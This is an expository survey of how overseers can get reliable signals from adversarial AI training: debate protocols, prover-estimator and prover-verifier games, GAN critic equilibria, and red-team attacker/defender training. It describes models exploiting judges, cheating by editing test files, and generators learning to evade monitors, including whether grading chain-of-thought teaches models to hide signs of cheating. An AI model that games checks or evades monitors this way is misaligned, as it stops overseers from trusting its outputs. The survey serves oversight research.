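Sobel (2007) points out in *Cheap Talk* that a message can carry information only if senders who know different things want the listener to do different things. A generator rewarded only for acceptance will therefore call every program sound, and a critic rewarded only for rejection will call every program faulty, even though the critic's interests aren't exactly opposed to the overseer's. Their assertions alone can't help her, so she needs something she can check.

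### Two opponents and a judge

Economists also study games in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* calls them games of "persuasion" or "verifiable disclosure". Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between such speakers reveals all the relevant information.

Suppose a program failed three of twelve tests. The generator wants a judge to accept the program, and the critic wants her to reject it. Each can show her any test result or withhold it, but neither can forge one. The generator shows the nine passes and the critic shows the three failures. Every result helps one of them, so the judge sees all twelve, even if she didn't know how many tests there were.

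If only the generator speaks, a judge who knows there were twelve tests will ask about the missing three and assume the worst. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between speakers may be unnecessary when the decision maker is this well informed and suspicious. When she isn't, competition alone is generally not enough, since two generators who both want acceptance would hide the same failures. Competition can replace her knowledge and suspicion if the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if she is trying to advance the speakers' own welfare. Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition for full revelation is that, in each possible state, some sender wants that state to be known.

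*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that adding a sender can leave the receiver worse off when senders must give up some payoff to disclose verifiable information, because each sender may disclose less as the others disclose more. This could happen with two critics that each lose reward for every check.

The order of speaking matters too. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) compares ways for a manager to consult agents who may try to influence her. The only one that is efficient, robust to collusion and free of unnecessary parts is to consult agents with opposed interests one after another, in public. The paper proves that this protocol always has an equilibrium in which everybody does as well as they would under complete information, though the agents may not reach that equilibrium.

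### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed to train AI systems in this way. Their simplest version goes as follows.

1. Two agents receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and the answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.
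5. The game is zero-sum, and each agent tries to win.

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues hope that, if this is true, both agents will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium. Both may then give the same answer. In that case, the judge's verdict would show only which agent argued better, and the overseer would learn from the answer they agree on.

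Counting primes shows how a debate can settle a question that is too big for the judge. There are 168 primes below 1,000, with 95 below 500 and 73 above. Suppose Alice claims there are 170, made up of 95 and 75. Bob replies that her count for the upper half is wrong. Alice now has to divide her 75 between 500–750, which has 37 primes, and 750–1,000, which has 36, so at least one of her new figures must be wrong. Bob challenges a wrong one, and after about ten halvings they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check that Alice's figures add up and whether that number is prime. If Alice tells the truth from the start, Bob has no winning reply. For numbers of up to a thousand digits, the debate would take only about 3,300 halvings.

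Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this result. With perfect play, debate lets a judge with modest computing power solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks one agent's answer can solve only the problems in NP, which have short proofs. The theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy for debate between real systems.

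"AI Safety via Debate" tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained beforehand to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen nonzero pixels, and it never saw the whole image. One debater had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge.

| | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, random pixels | 48.2% | 59.4% |
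| Debate, liar can change its story | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Debate, liar names its digit first | 85.2% | 88.9% |

In the last row, the honest debater had to beat all nine possible lies about an image to win. The debaters chose their pixels by extensive search with full access to the judge, so they probably played close to optimally. This is good evidence that opposed debaters can help a weak judge find the truth when neither can fake evidence, but weaker evidence about debates in natural language, where debaters can fake it.

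Debate can't help if nobody can produce any evidence. If Alice says a hidden coin landed heads and Bob says tails, the judge will be right half the time, however well they argue. But the judge doesn't need to see all the evidence. In a game designed by Irving and colleagues, two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal only one pixel. If Alice claims a certain pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can win by revealing it. If he doesn't, he concedes the point, and his silence is informative because he could easily have exposed a lie. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie successfully in informal games on their website.

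Irving and colleagues worried that judges might believe whatever they want to hear, and the early experiments gave mixed results. According to the review in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Parrish and colleagues found that debates didn't help people answer questions about short stories. Michael and colleagues later found that they did, on the same questions, and attributed the difference to longer debates, judges who couldn't read the story at all, and letting the judge question the debaters. Another team found that both human and AI judges became more accurate as the debaters became stronger. In the 2024 paper's own experiments, training models to win debates against themselves made judges more accurate. A judge can therefore learn more from better-trained debaters even though their win rate against each other stays at one half.

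### Prover-estimator debate

A dishonest debater can split an easy question into parts so hard that neither side can find the flaw, even if both know there is one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol in which the critic doesn't have to find it. The prover makes the argument, and the critic, called the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true.

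1. Alice answers a yes/no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw turns his probability into a yes or a no, and Alice earns a reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice states whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She also splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
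4. The procedure draws one combination using Bob's probabilities and works out whether it would make the larger claim true. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction. Bob's payoff is the reverse.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process from step 2 with higher stakes.
6. In the last round, the human judge's decision on the remaining claim replaces the random draw.

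Suppose a program is safe only if all ten of its modules are. Alice claims it is safe, but one module is faulty, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives the whole program a 0% chance of being safe and each module a 90% chance. These numbers are consistent because he is sure exactly one of the ten is faulty. Alice then picks a module and says 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the judge finds the module safe and she gains 0.1, and one time out of ten she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. Saying 90% is too high also gains her nothing on average.

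If Alice could tell that module 4 was the faulty one, she could pick it, say "too high" and gain 0.9, so Bob would have to lower his estimate for it. At equilibrium, Alice can't distinguish his probabilities from the truth, on average over the questions. His 90% is the best estimate anyone with Alice's abilities could give, rather than a measure of how safe each module really is. A stronger Alice would force him to give sharper numbers. A GAN's critic outputs one half for a similar reason, but Bob's estimates can vary between claims, so the overseer can use them to decide where to look.

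Now suppose that all ten modules are safe and Bob gives the same estimates. Alice picks any module, says "too low", and gains 0.1 when the judge agrees with her. That is a small reward for exposing an estimate of 0% for a program that is certainly safe, and with a thousand modules it would be only 0.001.

The protocol therefore works well only for arguments that don't depend on every part being right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if subclaims that are each wrong with probability at most ε change the conclusion with probability at most ρε. For the ten modules ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of a fault in each one can make the program certain to be unsafe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there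 are.

If Alice answers honestly and her argument is stable, her average payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the splitting. If she is right on only some of the questions, Bob can limit her average payoff to that fraction of 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error. With ρ = 2 and d = 3, for example, an honest Alice gets at least 0.0625, while one who is right 60% of the time gets at most about 0.0375. The overseer can therefore judge how training went from Alice's average payoff, but not from the win rate between two equal debaters.

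But the payoff is a good indicator only if Bob plays well, because a weak Bob would let a dishonest Alice earn as much as an honest one. The theorem assumes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player (here Alice) commits to a strategy and the other gives the best reply to it. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, and the amount he needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per step, so that number has to stay small. One attempt to train models on this protocol has failed, as the next section describes.

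A correct argument that isn't stable loses, so the protocol will reject some true claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose this over accepting false claims because the protocol can't tell correct unstable arguments from incorrect ones. They also stress that the guarantee holds on average, and that the payoff in a single debate is an imperfect sign of who was right. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

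### Prover-verifier games

An overseer could also train the listener to require evidence. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trains a powerful prover against a weaker verifier. The verifier is rewarded for answering a yes/no question correctly, and the prover is rewarded when the verifier answers "yes", whether or not that is correct. One task was to decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus, and the verifier learned to check that spot. When there was no plus, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected it.

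The verifier's verdict remains informative at this equilibrium, even though the prover always tries to get a "yes", because the prover can't put a plus sign into an image that doesn't have one. A GAN's generator, by contrast, can change its pictures until nothing distinguishes them from real ones.

This good outcome depends on who chooses a strategy first and on when the players see the problem. Anil and colleagues analysed all eight possible orders, and in six of them the verifier can ignore the prover at equilibrium.

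| Order of play | Equilibrium in which the verifier ignores the prover? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prover and verifier together, then the problem | Yes | Neither gains by changing alone |
| Prover, verifier, problem | Yes | The prover does best by sending messages with no information |
| Any order in which the verifier sees the problem before choosing (four orders) | Yes | The verifier can choose a rule that always gives the right answer to that one problem |
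| Verifier, prover, problem | No | The verifier gains by committing to check evidence |
| Verifier, problem, prover | No | The verifier gains by committing to check evidence |

When the prover and verifier choose their strategies simultaneously, a verifier that ignores the messages gives the prover no reason to send useful ones, and useless messages give the verifier no reason to read them. If the verifier instead commits first to answering yes only if the coordinates lead to a plus, the prover does best by sending the right coordinates whenever they exist. Police gain in the same way by announcing their patrol rate in advance. The result assumes that a reliable way of checking exists and that the verifier can learn it.

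In experiments on two simple tasks, verifiers that trained against a self-interested prover learned sensible checks, which held up even when the researchers froze the verifier and optimised the prover's messages directly to fool it. Verifiers that trained with a fully cooperative prover were easy to deceive. This is good evidence that a verifier learns what to check by training against an opponent, though the tasks were far simpler than judging a program or an essay.

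*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) applied the idea to language models. The prover plays either a helpful role, where it should give correct solutions, or a "sneaky" one, where it should give wrong ones. In both roles, it gets more reward when the verifier finds its solution convincing. The verifier therefore has to be robust only to provers from the same family of models as the one the overseer relies on. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) separates finding an answer from making it checkable. A fixed model solves the problem, and a second model rewrites the solution in a form the verifier can check, without changing the answer. This separation matters to an overseer because a model can be wrong on some problems and still give sound, checkable proofs on others.

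### How much the critic's training adds

All these protocols optimise the critic as well as the generator. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, tested whether optimising the critic makes any difference. In its experiments a model proposes a solution, a critic attacks it, and in some versions the proposer replies. The critic's instructions forbid it to concede, so its verdict is always "wrong", and the judge can learn from the critic only through its arguments.

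The team used best-of-n selection, drawing n samples and keeping the one with the best score, because it takes less compute than retraining models. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, read each exchange and scored how likely the solution was to be correct. An optimised critic picks the critique that lowers this score most, and an optimised proposer picks the solution whose score stays highest after critique. The team then checked how often the chosen solution was actually correct.

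The team picked 28 questions that Sonnet usually got wrong but sometimes got right. They were programming problems (LiveCodeBench), grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) and mathematical proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check.

Without a critic, stronger selection on the programming problems chose solutions that the judge scored higher but that were correct less often, because the proposer was exploiting the judge's mistakes. On the grid puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so a weak judge doesn't always cause this problem.

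Adding a critic generally raised accuracy over optimising against the judge alone. The proposer also won less often on the programming problems and the proofs, as expected if the critic was exposing wrong solutions. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and the puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. To check whether debate helped only because it produced more text, the team gave the proposer extra room to think instead. Debate still did better than extra thinking on the programming problems and the puzzles, but worse on the proofs.

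Optimising the critic made no detectable difference to average accuracy in any of the three domains, and neither did optimising the rebuttal. Results were similar with other debaters and judges, and on 30 randomly selected questions.

Results varied by problem. Optimising the critic helped on half of the ten programming problems, usually because stronger critiques contained a numerical counterexample. In one case, the proposer had guessed a formula for the average number of steps that a random walk needs to visit every point of a small network. A weak critique went through several cases in which the formula seemed to work, and left the proposer with a 59% chance of winning. A strong critique included a case where the formula gives 6, claimed that the right answer was 4, and cut the proposer's chance to zero. The right answer is 5, so the critique identified a real fault but got the arithmetic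 wrong, and the judge accepted it anyway. An overseer who worked through the example would learn that the formula fails and that this judge doesn't check the critic's arithmetic.

On another problem, even the strongest critique contained no working counterexample, and optimising the critic reduced accuracy. Selecting for persuasive critiques helps only if the critic can find the fault.

According to a follow-up comment on the study, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, but picking the most damaging critique added very little, except on the programming problems with a rebuttal. Most of the benefit of extra critiques seems to have come from giving the judge several independent looks at the solution, and less from making the critic more adversarial.

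Arcadia Alignment doesn't claim to have shown that optimising the critic is useless. As selection gets stronger, the results depend on fewer samples and become noisier, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit. The questions may also have been too easy, or the proposer's optimisation too weak, for a stronger critic to matter. Real training could teach a proposer tricks that fool the judge on every question, which selection within a single question can't reveal. The debaters couldn't reason privately before answering, so critics often raised several false complaints before a real one, which may have made the judge distrust them. The team tried only one set of debater prompts. All three domains have answers that a computer can check, but an overseer would most need debate where no such check exists.

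## Whether training reaches equilibrium, and how an overseer could tell

The guarantees in the equilibrium view all assume that the generator and critic have reached equilibrium. An overseer can't observe that directly. She can see that the critic has stopped finding faults, but that can happen for several reasons.

### Three causes of one half

Suppose the critic in the pet example sorts a mixed pile of real and generated pictures and gets half of them right. There are at least three possible causes:

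1. The generator matches the collection, so no critic could do better.
2. The critic is too weak to judge. Its network may be too small, its training too short, or its view of the pictures too narrow. A critic that receives only the average brightness of each picture can't notice that the generator makes too many rabbits, although a critic that sees the animals is right 65% of the time.
3. The critic memorised its training data. It has learned one by one which of its training pictures are real, and it has no general rule to apply to a new picture.

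Three accuracy figures help to tell them apart:

| | Critic, on its training pictures | Critic, on new pictures | A new and stronger critic, on new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched generator | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Weak critic | About 50% | About 50% | Above 50% |
| Critic that memorised | Near 100% | About 50% | 50% if the generator matches, higher if it doesn't |

The scores can also help an overseer tell whether training has reached equilibrium. A critic that has memorised its training pictures may score a new picture 0.98 or 0.03, but these scores are unrelated to where the picture came from, so its accuracy on new pictures is still one half.

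One half is the right benchmark only when the critic judges one output at a time and half of the outputs are real. *GLARE* (2026) trains a language model to forecast social dynamics. Its critic sees one real response and several from the model, and must score the real one highest. With seven responses from the model, a critic that had learned nothing would succeed one time in eight.

### Whether there is an equilibrium to reach

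Goodfellow and colleagues proved that an equilibrium exists if the critic can be any function and the generator can match the data. Most later studies of GAN equilibria also assume networks of unlimited capacity, as *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) points out. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) shows with proofs and numerical experiments that a GAN game may lack even a local Nash equilibrium, a pair of networks in which neither can gain by changing slightly on its own.

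Farnia and Ozdaglar proposed a weaker notion than Nash equilibrium, the proximal equilibrium. When the generator changes, the critic may respond, but it incurs a penalty for moving far from its current strategy. A very large penalty holds the critic still, which gives a Nash equilibrium, and zero penalty gives a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the generator moves first. They proved that the best generator in a Wasserstein GAN is part of a proximal equilibrium.

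A GAN may have no equilibrium even when its generator can match the real data exactly. *On the Nash equilibrium of moment-matching GANs for stationary Gaussian processes* (Zhang, 2022) studies random signals whose statistical behaviour does not change over time. The generator produces signals of the same kind, and the critic searches for the direction in which the spread of the real and generated samples differs most.

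A simplified version with two time steps shows how training can fail to reach equilibrium. Suppose the true variance of the signal is 1 at both steps, but in the finite sample of real signals it is 1.1 at the first step and 0.9 at the second. The generator must use one variance, v, for both steps. The critic picks a step and scores the squared difference between v and the sample variance there. If v is 1 and the critic picks the first step, the generator gains by moving v to 1.1. The critic then moves to the second step, where the difference is now 0.2, and the generator moves v to 0.9, so the two never settle. Zhang proved more generally that, for this type of critic and a finite sample, there is almost surely no Nash equilibrium.

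The result depends on the choice of critic. In the simplified game, a critic that had to average over both steps would measure a variance of 1.0 in the sample. The generator could match that exactly, and neither player could then gain by changing its strategy. Zhang proved that critics that respect the signals' symmetry in this way can give the game a single Nash equilibrium, at which the generator approaches the truth as the sample grows. With another type of critic, the generator approaches the truth at a point that isn't a Nash equilibrium, and the usual training method is nearly stable there.

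An overseer shouldn't take the absence of a Nash equilibrium as a sign of a bad generator. In the simplified game, v = 1 is exactly right, but the best critic still detects a difference because of chance variation in the sample.

### Settling and circling

Even when an equilibrium exists, training may circle around it. In a simple example, a GAN's real pictures all sit at position 0 on a line, and the generator puts all of its pictures at position y, starting at 1. The critic scores a picture at position p as x times p, so x is the slope of its scores. The critic is trained to score real pictures above generated ones, and the generator is trained to raise the scores of its own pictures. The only equilibrium is x = 0 and y = 0, where the critic gives every picture the same score and the generator matches the data.

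Suppose both players take small gradient steps at the same time, so that x falls by 0.1y and y rises by 0.1x at each step. The critic's slope turns negative and pushes the generator towards 0. The generator is almost at 0 by about step 16, but it overshoots because the critic's slope is then at its steepest. By step 31 or 32 the slope is back to zero and the generator is at −1.17, further from the data than when it started. After 100 steps the pair is 1.64 times as far from equilibrium as at the beginning.

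This critic is flat when the generator is furthest from the data and steepest when the generator matches it. An overseer who treated a flat critic as a sign of equilibrium would be wrong each time she looked. (Circling is thus a further cause of an uninformative verdict, though a temporary one.)

Penalising the critic's slope makes the toy game converge. If each step also shrinks x by a tenth, the pair spirals inwards, and after 100 steps the generator is within 0.01 of the data. The paper introducing R3GAN, an image generator from 2025, proves a similar result for larger networks. With the relativistic loss and penalties on the critic's slope at both real and generated pictures, training converges if it starts close enough to equilibrium. This local result doesn't show whether training that starts far away will ever get close.

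*Interactive Critique-Revision Training for Reliable Structured LLM Generation* (Yu, Imani and colleagues, 2026) gives a comparable result for language models that fill in tax forms. The generator proposes an entry, and the critic either stays silent or objects with a claim, an argument and evidence. The generator then keeps or revises the entry. In this non-zero-sum game, the critic earns a point during training for objecting to a wrong entry or staying silent about a right one, judged against known answers, so silence from a well-trained critic is evidence that the entry is right. In the experiments, training increased correct silence and reduced missed errors.

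Under standard assumptions about the training noise, their theorem shows that any isolated stable point where training settles is a candidate for a local equilibrium, but it doesn't guarantee that training will settle. The debate safety case of Buhl and colleagues requires a global equilibrium, not just a local one.

### What BigGAN's critic had learned

The critic in BigGAN, an image generator from 2018, is the standard example of a critic that memorised. The forum post *GAN Discriminators Don’t Generalize?* quotes its developers' test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The critic classified more than 98% of the training images correctly but only 50–55% of the validation images, which it had never seen. The developers called the validation result no better than random guessing and concluded that the critic was memorising. They didn't mind, because they thought its job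 was to give the generator a useful signal, not to generalise.

The post's author asked why the figure wasn't close to zero. A critic that accepted only the images it had memorised would reject every new one. Another commenter replied that guessing gives 50%.

Both may have missed that ImageNet's validation set contains only real images. A critic that answered "real" every time would score 100% on it, so we also need to know how often the critic accepts generated images. The developers reported that its loss approached zero during training, which suggests that it rejected nearly all of them. Suppose it rejected 98% of generated images and accepted 52.5% of new real ones. On an equal mix of the two, it would be about 75% accurate. An image it accepted would be real 96% of the time, but one it rejected would be generated only 67% of the time. The 98% rejection rate is a guess, because the quoted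 test didn't measure it. The drop in accuracy from 98% on real training images to about 50% on new ones is still clear evidence of memorising, but it doesn't show that the critic had learned nothing else.

More data may help keep training stable. BigGAN's training on ImageNet tended to collapse, while training on a much larger collection, JFT-300M, stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of steps. One commenter worked out that those runs went through the data four or five times at most, which makes memorising individual images unlikely. The quoted passages give no accuracy figures for the critic in those runs.

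### Critics trained against language models

Researchers have recently started to train GAN-style critics against language models. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) used one to train small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat's text without access to its internal probabilities. The critic reads a response from each model and learns to score GPT-5-Chat's higher. The critic's score is the small model's reward.

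The small model and the critic both go through a warm-up first, in which the small model trains directly on GPT-5-Chat's responses and the critic learns to tell the two models' responses apart. For a small model with 7 billion parameters, the full method scored 50.8 on the main test, with GPT-4o as the judge. Without the critic's warm-up, the score was 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 from direct imitation alone. Chi and colleagues explain that a critic that hasn't warmed up can't give informative enough feedback. Doubling the critic's size lowered the score to 50.5.

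Chi and colleagues also tried training the critic on the warmed-up model's responses, then freezing it and using its score as the reward. After about 300 steps, the model was exploiting the critic with responses of up to 1,300 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while GPT-5-Chat's responses averaged 329 on the test set. With a critic that kept adapting, training stayed stable for thousands of steps, but that doesn't show it reached equilibrium. They chose the final version of each model by its GPT-4o score, among versions whose responses had an acceptable length, and they give no accuracy figures for the critic. We therefore can't tell whether the critic ended up unable to distinguish the two models' responses or could still do so easily.

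In *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026), the critic learns to tell a model's outputs from human or other demonstrations. The model's reward is the critic's score multiplied by the result of an automatic check, so an output that fails the check earns nothing. When the critic read whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the model's stories swung up and down during training. Training was steadier when the critic saw only a short description of each story's plot, style and tone. Damani and colleagues say they reduced the instability but did not eliminate it.

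Two of their results suggest that the generator didn't match its demonstrations. A generator that matched human writers would win half of its comparisons with human stories, and theirs won 22%, up from 2%. A critic that reads only descriptions of the stories might still be unable to tell the generator's from the human ones, because the remaining faults may lie in what the descriptions leave out.

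The other result comes from arithmetic puzzles on which a model could cheat by editing the file that tests its answer. A tenth of the demonstrations cheated in this way, so a perfect imitator would cheat 10% of the time. The trained model did better than the demonstrations, cheating 1% of the time, while models trained on the check without a critic cheated on more than 96% of puzzles. Cheating rose around step 30, then fell quickly. Damani and colleagues suggest that the critic learned to recognise cheating once it became common. An overseer would therefore learn more about this model's tendency to cheat from the critic's record at step 30 than from its verdicts at the end.

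*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) tries to keep the critic useful by changing its reward. The critic scores slices of a model's reasoning and, besides the usual GAN reward, earns an "alignment reward" meant to keep its feedback calibrated and relevant to the task.

### An attacker that got worse with training

*MAGIC*'s team concluded that their attacker and defender were approaching equilibrium because the attacker's improvement had slowed. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, offer a less comfortable explanation. They describe two ways in which such training goes wrong:

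1. The attacker narrows. They sort attacks into 120 types, from 12 categories of harm and 10 styles of disguise, and measure how evenly the attacker spreads its attempts. An attacker has collapsed if this spread falls below a set fraction of its maximum.
2. The defender forgets. They take attacks that worked at an earlier stage and replay them against the current defender. If those attacks succeeded 60% of the time then and 75% now, the defender has forgotten by 15 percentage points.

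Each problem makes the other worse, because an attacker that uses only a few types of attack gives the defender no practice against the others. To counter both, Yu, Wen and colleagues reward the attacker for trying neglected types of attack and keep retraining the defender on old attacks that may still work.

Several attackers were then tested on 600 harmful requests, and GPT-4o judged whether each attack succeeded. Four of the defenders were models that no attacker had trained against.

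| Attacker | Average success against the four unseen models | Success against *MAGIC*'s defender |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.5% | 10.5% |
| *MAGIC*, step 150 | 43.9% | 7.7% |
| *MAGIC*, step 300 | 14.3% | 3.8% |
| *DACE*, step 300 | 67.7% | 16.3% |

In *MAGIC*, the trained attacker's success rate fell to 3.8%, but the untrained attacker did almost three times as well against the same defender. The attacker could have gained by reverting to its untrained policy, so the pair wasn't at a Nash equilibrium. An overseer who watched only the trained attacker might have thought the defender nearly safe.

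The new method, *DACE*, didn't reach equilibrium either, at least as measured by attack success (the training rewards and judge were different). The untrained attacker succeeded against *DACE*'s defender 10.3% of the time, while *DACE*'s own attacker at step 300 succeeded 5.3% of the time, so the trained attacker isn't the defender's best opponent. Yu, Wen and colleagues take the 5.3% figure as evidence of a strong defender, and the defender is better than *MAGIC*'s against every outside attacker they tried. Attacks spread over several turns, which the training didn't cover, still succeeded on 79.1% of requests.

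The evidence that *MAGIC*'s attacker had become weak is stronger than the evidence that narrowing made it weak. In the last 15 training steps, *MAGIC*'s attacker used 46% of the attack types, while *DACE*'s used 88%. But their spreads were close by the measure used to define collapse, at 71% and 72% of the maximum. The comparison also comes from a team with a rival method, so it would be worth repeating independently.

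### Estimates near one half from a failure to learn

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, made what they describe as the first attempt to train language models on prover-estimator debate from start to finish. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. In each debate, the models argue over the claim that a particular option is correct. The prover keeps splitting the claim and the estimator rates each part, until the remaining claim is simple enough for a stronger model (GPT-5-mini or Gemini Flash 2.0) to decide. The stronger model checks that claim several times, and the majority decision counts.

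The prover and estimator started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and then trained separately. The estimator trained in every iteration to minimize the squared difference between its probability and the truth. The prover trained in every fifth iteration, with a reward for exposing the estimator's errors and reaching correct answers. Training ran for up to 100 iterations, so the prover had at most about 20 updates.

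The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no upward trend, and its error fluctuated between iterations. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the prover stayed close to the original model. Guan and Hou think a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the larger took four days to train for 120 iterations.

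In a sample debate from the 3-billion version, the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level, even though it had access to the passage. The prover's subclaims were also incoherent, and the last one was not directly connected to the one before it.

At the equilibrium of this game, an estimate near 0.5 would mean that nobody with the prover's abilities could tell whether the subclaim is true. Here the estimator had not learned to judge. GPT-5-mini and Gemini could decide such claims, so a better estimator could have given more informative estimates. Even the 60% accuracy may not reflect any skill. If 60% of the subclaims were true, an estimator that always leaned towards "true" would score the same, and Guan and Hou don't report how many were true.

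Guan and Hou write in their abstract that the models exploit weaknesses in the estimator or "collapse into non-informative equilibria". The results fit a simpler description, that neither model learned much. A prover that stays close to its starting point hasn't converged on a strategy. Guan and Hou also argue that the failure isn't only a matter of scale, but they list small models, limited computing power, shallow debates and noisy rewards among their limitations. The theory also requires an estimator with more computing power than the prover, and here the two were the same size. The study is good evidence that this protocol is hard to train, but weak evidence about its equilibrium.

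### Testing the pair from outside

An overseer can separate these cases by bringing in opponents that played no part in the training. The most direct test uses a fresh critic:

1. Freeze the generator.
2. Collect new outputs from it and an equal number of new real examples, and set some of each aside.
3. Train a new critic from scratch on the rest.
4. Measure its accuracy on the examples set aside.

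Arjovsky and Bottou trained a new discriminator against a fixed generator and found that it could separate a good GAN's pictures from real ones almost perfectly. Such a test gives firm evidence only when the new critic succeeds. If it is right 65% of the time on an even mix of real and generated samples, the total variation distance must be at least 0.3, because the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2. If it is right 50% of the time, the overseer has learned only that critics of this type, trained this way, can't find a difference.

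Lopez-Paz and Oquab turned the idea into a statistical test, the classifier two-sample test. If the two samples come from the same distribution, the classifier is right about each held-out example with probability one half. Its accuracy on n held-out examples then has a standard error of √(0.25/n), which is 0.005 for 10,000 examples. Chance alone would produce an accuracy above 50.8% only about one time in twenty, so the overseer can treat anything higher as evidence of a difference.

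With the same figures, a critic whose true accuracy is 51.25% would pass the threshold about 80% of the time, so the test would miss it about 20% of the time. Accuracy that high requires a total variation distance of at least 0.025 between real and generated answers. Halving the standard error takes four times as many examples. A fault that appears in one generated answer in a thousand, and never in real ones, raises the best critic's accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points, a tenth of a standard error.

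A fresh critic tests whether the critic could do better. The duality gap, which Grnarova and colleagues proposed as a measure for GANs, tests both players. To find it, the overseer calculates the score of the best possible critic against the current generator and subtracts the lowest score that any generator could get against the current critic. The result is never negative, and it is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. For the pet example it comes to:

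| Generator | Critic's scores for dogs, cats, rabbits | Best critic's score | Lowest score a generator could get | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too many rabbits | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | −1.253 | −1.386 | 0.133 |
| Too many rabbits | 0.71, 0.5, 0.29 | −1.253 | −1.879 | 0.626 |
| Matched | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | −1.386 | −1.386 | 0 |

The first and last critics behave identically, but their gaps differ. The middle row has the largest gap because the generator could also gain by making only dogs.

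Nobody can search all possible critics and generators, so the overseer trains a copy of each network for a while against the frozen opponent and uses the scores the copies reach. If the copies train badly, the gap looks smaller than it is. If every critic in the search responds only to brightness, the gap is zero even for a generator that makes too many rabbits.

The gap also can't reach zero in a game without a Nash equilibrium, however good the generator is. In the game with two time steps, the gap is 0.01 at v = 1, even though the generator is exactly right there. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* therefore uses proximal equilibria, in which the critic may adjust a little whenever the generator changes.

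For language models, any replacement that does better shows that a gap exists. When Yu, Wen and colleagues swapped *MAGIC*'s trained attacker for the untrained one, they in effect measured part of that gap without any further training.

### A monitor kept out of training

Instead of training a new critic at the end, an overseer could keep one separate from the start. Suppose 10% of a generator's answers are faulty, and a monitor flags 80% of the faulty answers and 5% of the sound ones. A flagged answer is then faulty 64% of the time, and an unflagged one 2.3% of the time. Now suppose training rewards the generator for getting past the monitor, and the generator learns to make faulty answers that are flagged only as often as sound ones. An answer is then faulty 10% of the time whether or not it is flagged, so the monitor's flags no longer carry any information, even though the monitor hasn't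 changed.

With Chi and colleagues' frozen critic, this took only about 300 steps. *MAGIC* illustrates the benefit of an outside judge. After training, GPT-4o, which had played no part in it, found far more harmful responses than Qwen3Guard, whose scores had been used to train the defender.

Keeping the monitor out of the reward doesn't protect it completely. If a developer discards every model that sets it off, the only faulty models left are ones it missed. Suppose one model in ten is faulty and the monitor detects 90% of the faulty ones without false alarms. About 1.1% of the models that pass are faulty, down from 10%, but running the same monitor again won't find them. Still, discarding a few models favors undetected faults far less strongly than thousands of training steps against the monitor would.

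AI companies face this problem with the reasoning that language models write out before they answer. A monitor can read it for signs of cheating, but if the reward also depends on the reasoning, training may teach a model to leave those signs out. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that OpenAI accidentally showed the reasoning to graders that help set the reward in some training runs for its recent models. OpenAI presented evidence that this hadn't made the models harder to monitor, and Redwood Research mostly agreed with its analysis.

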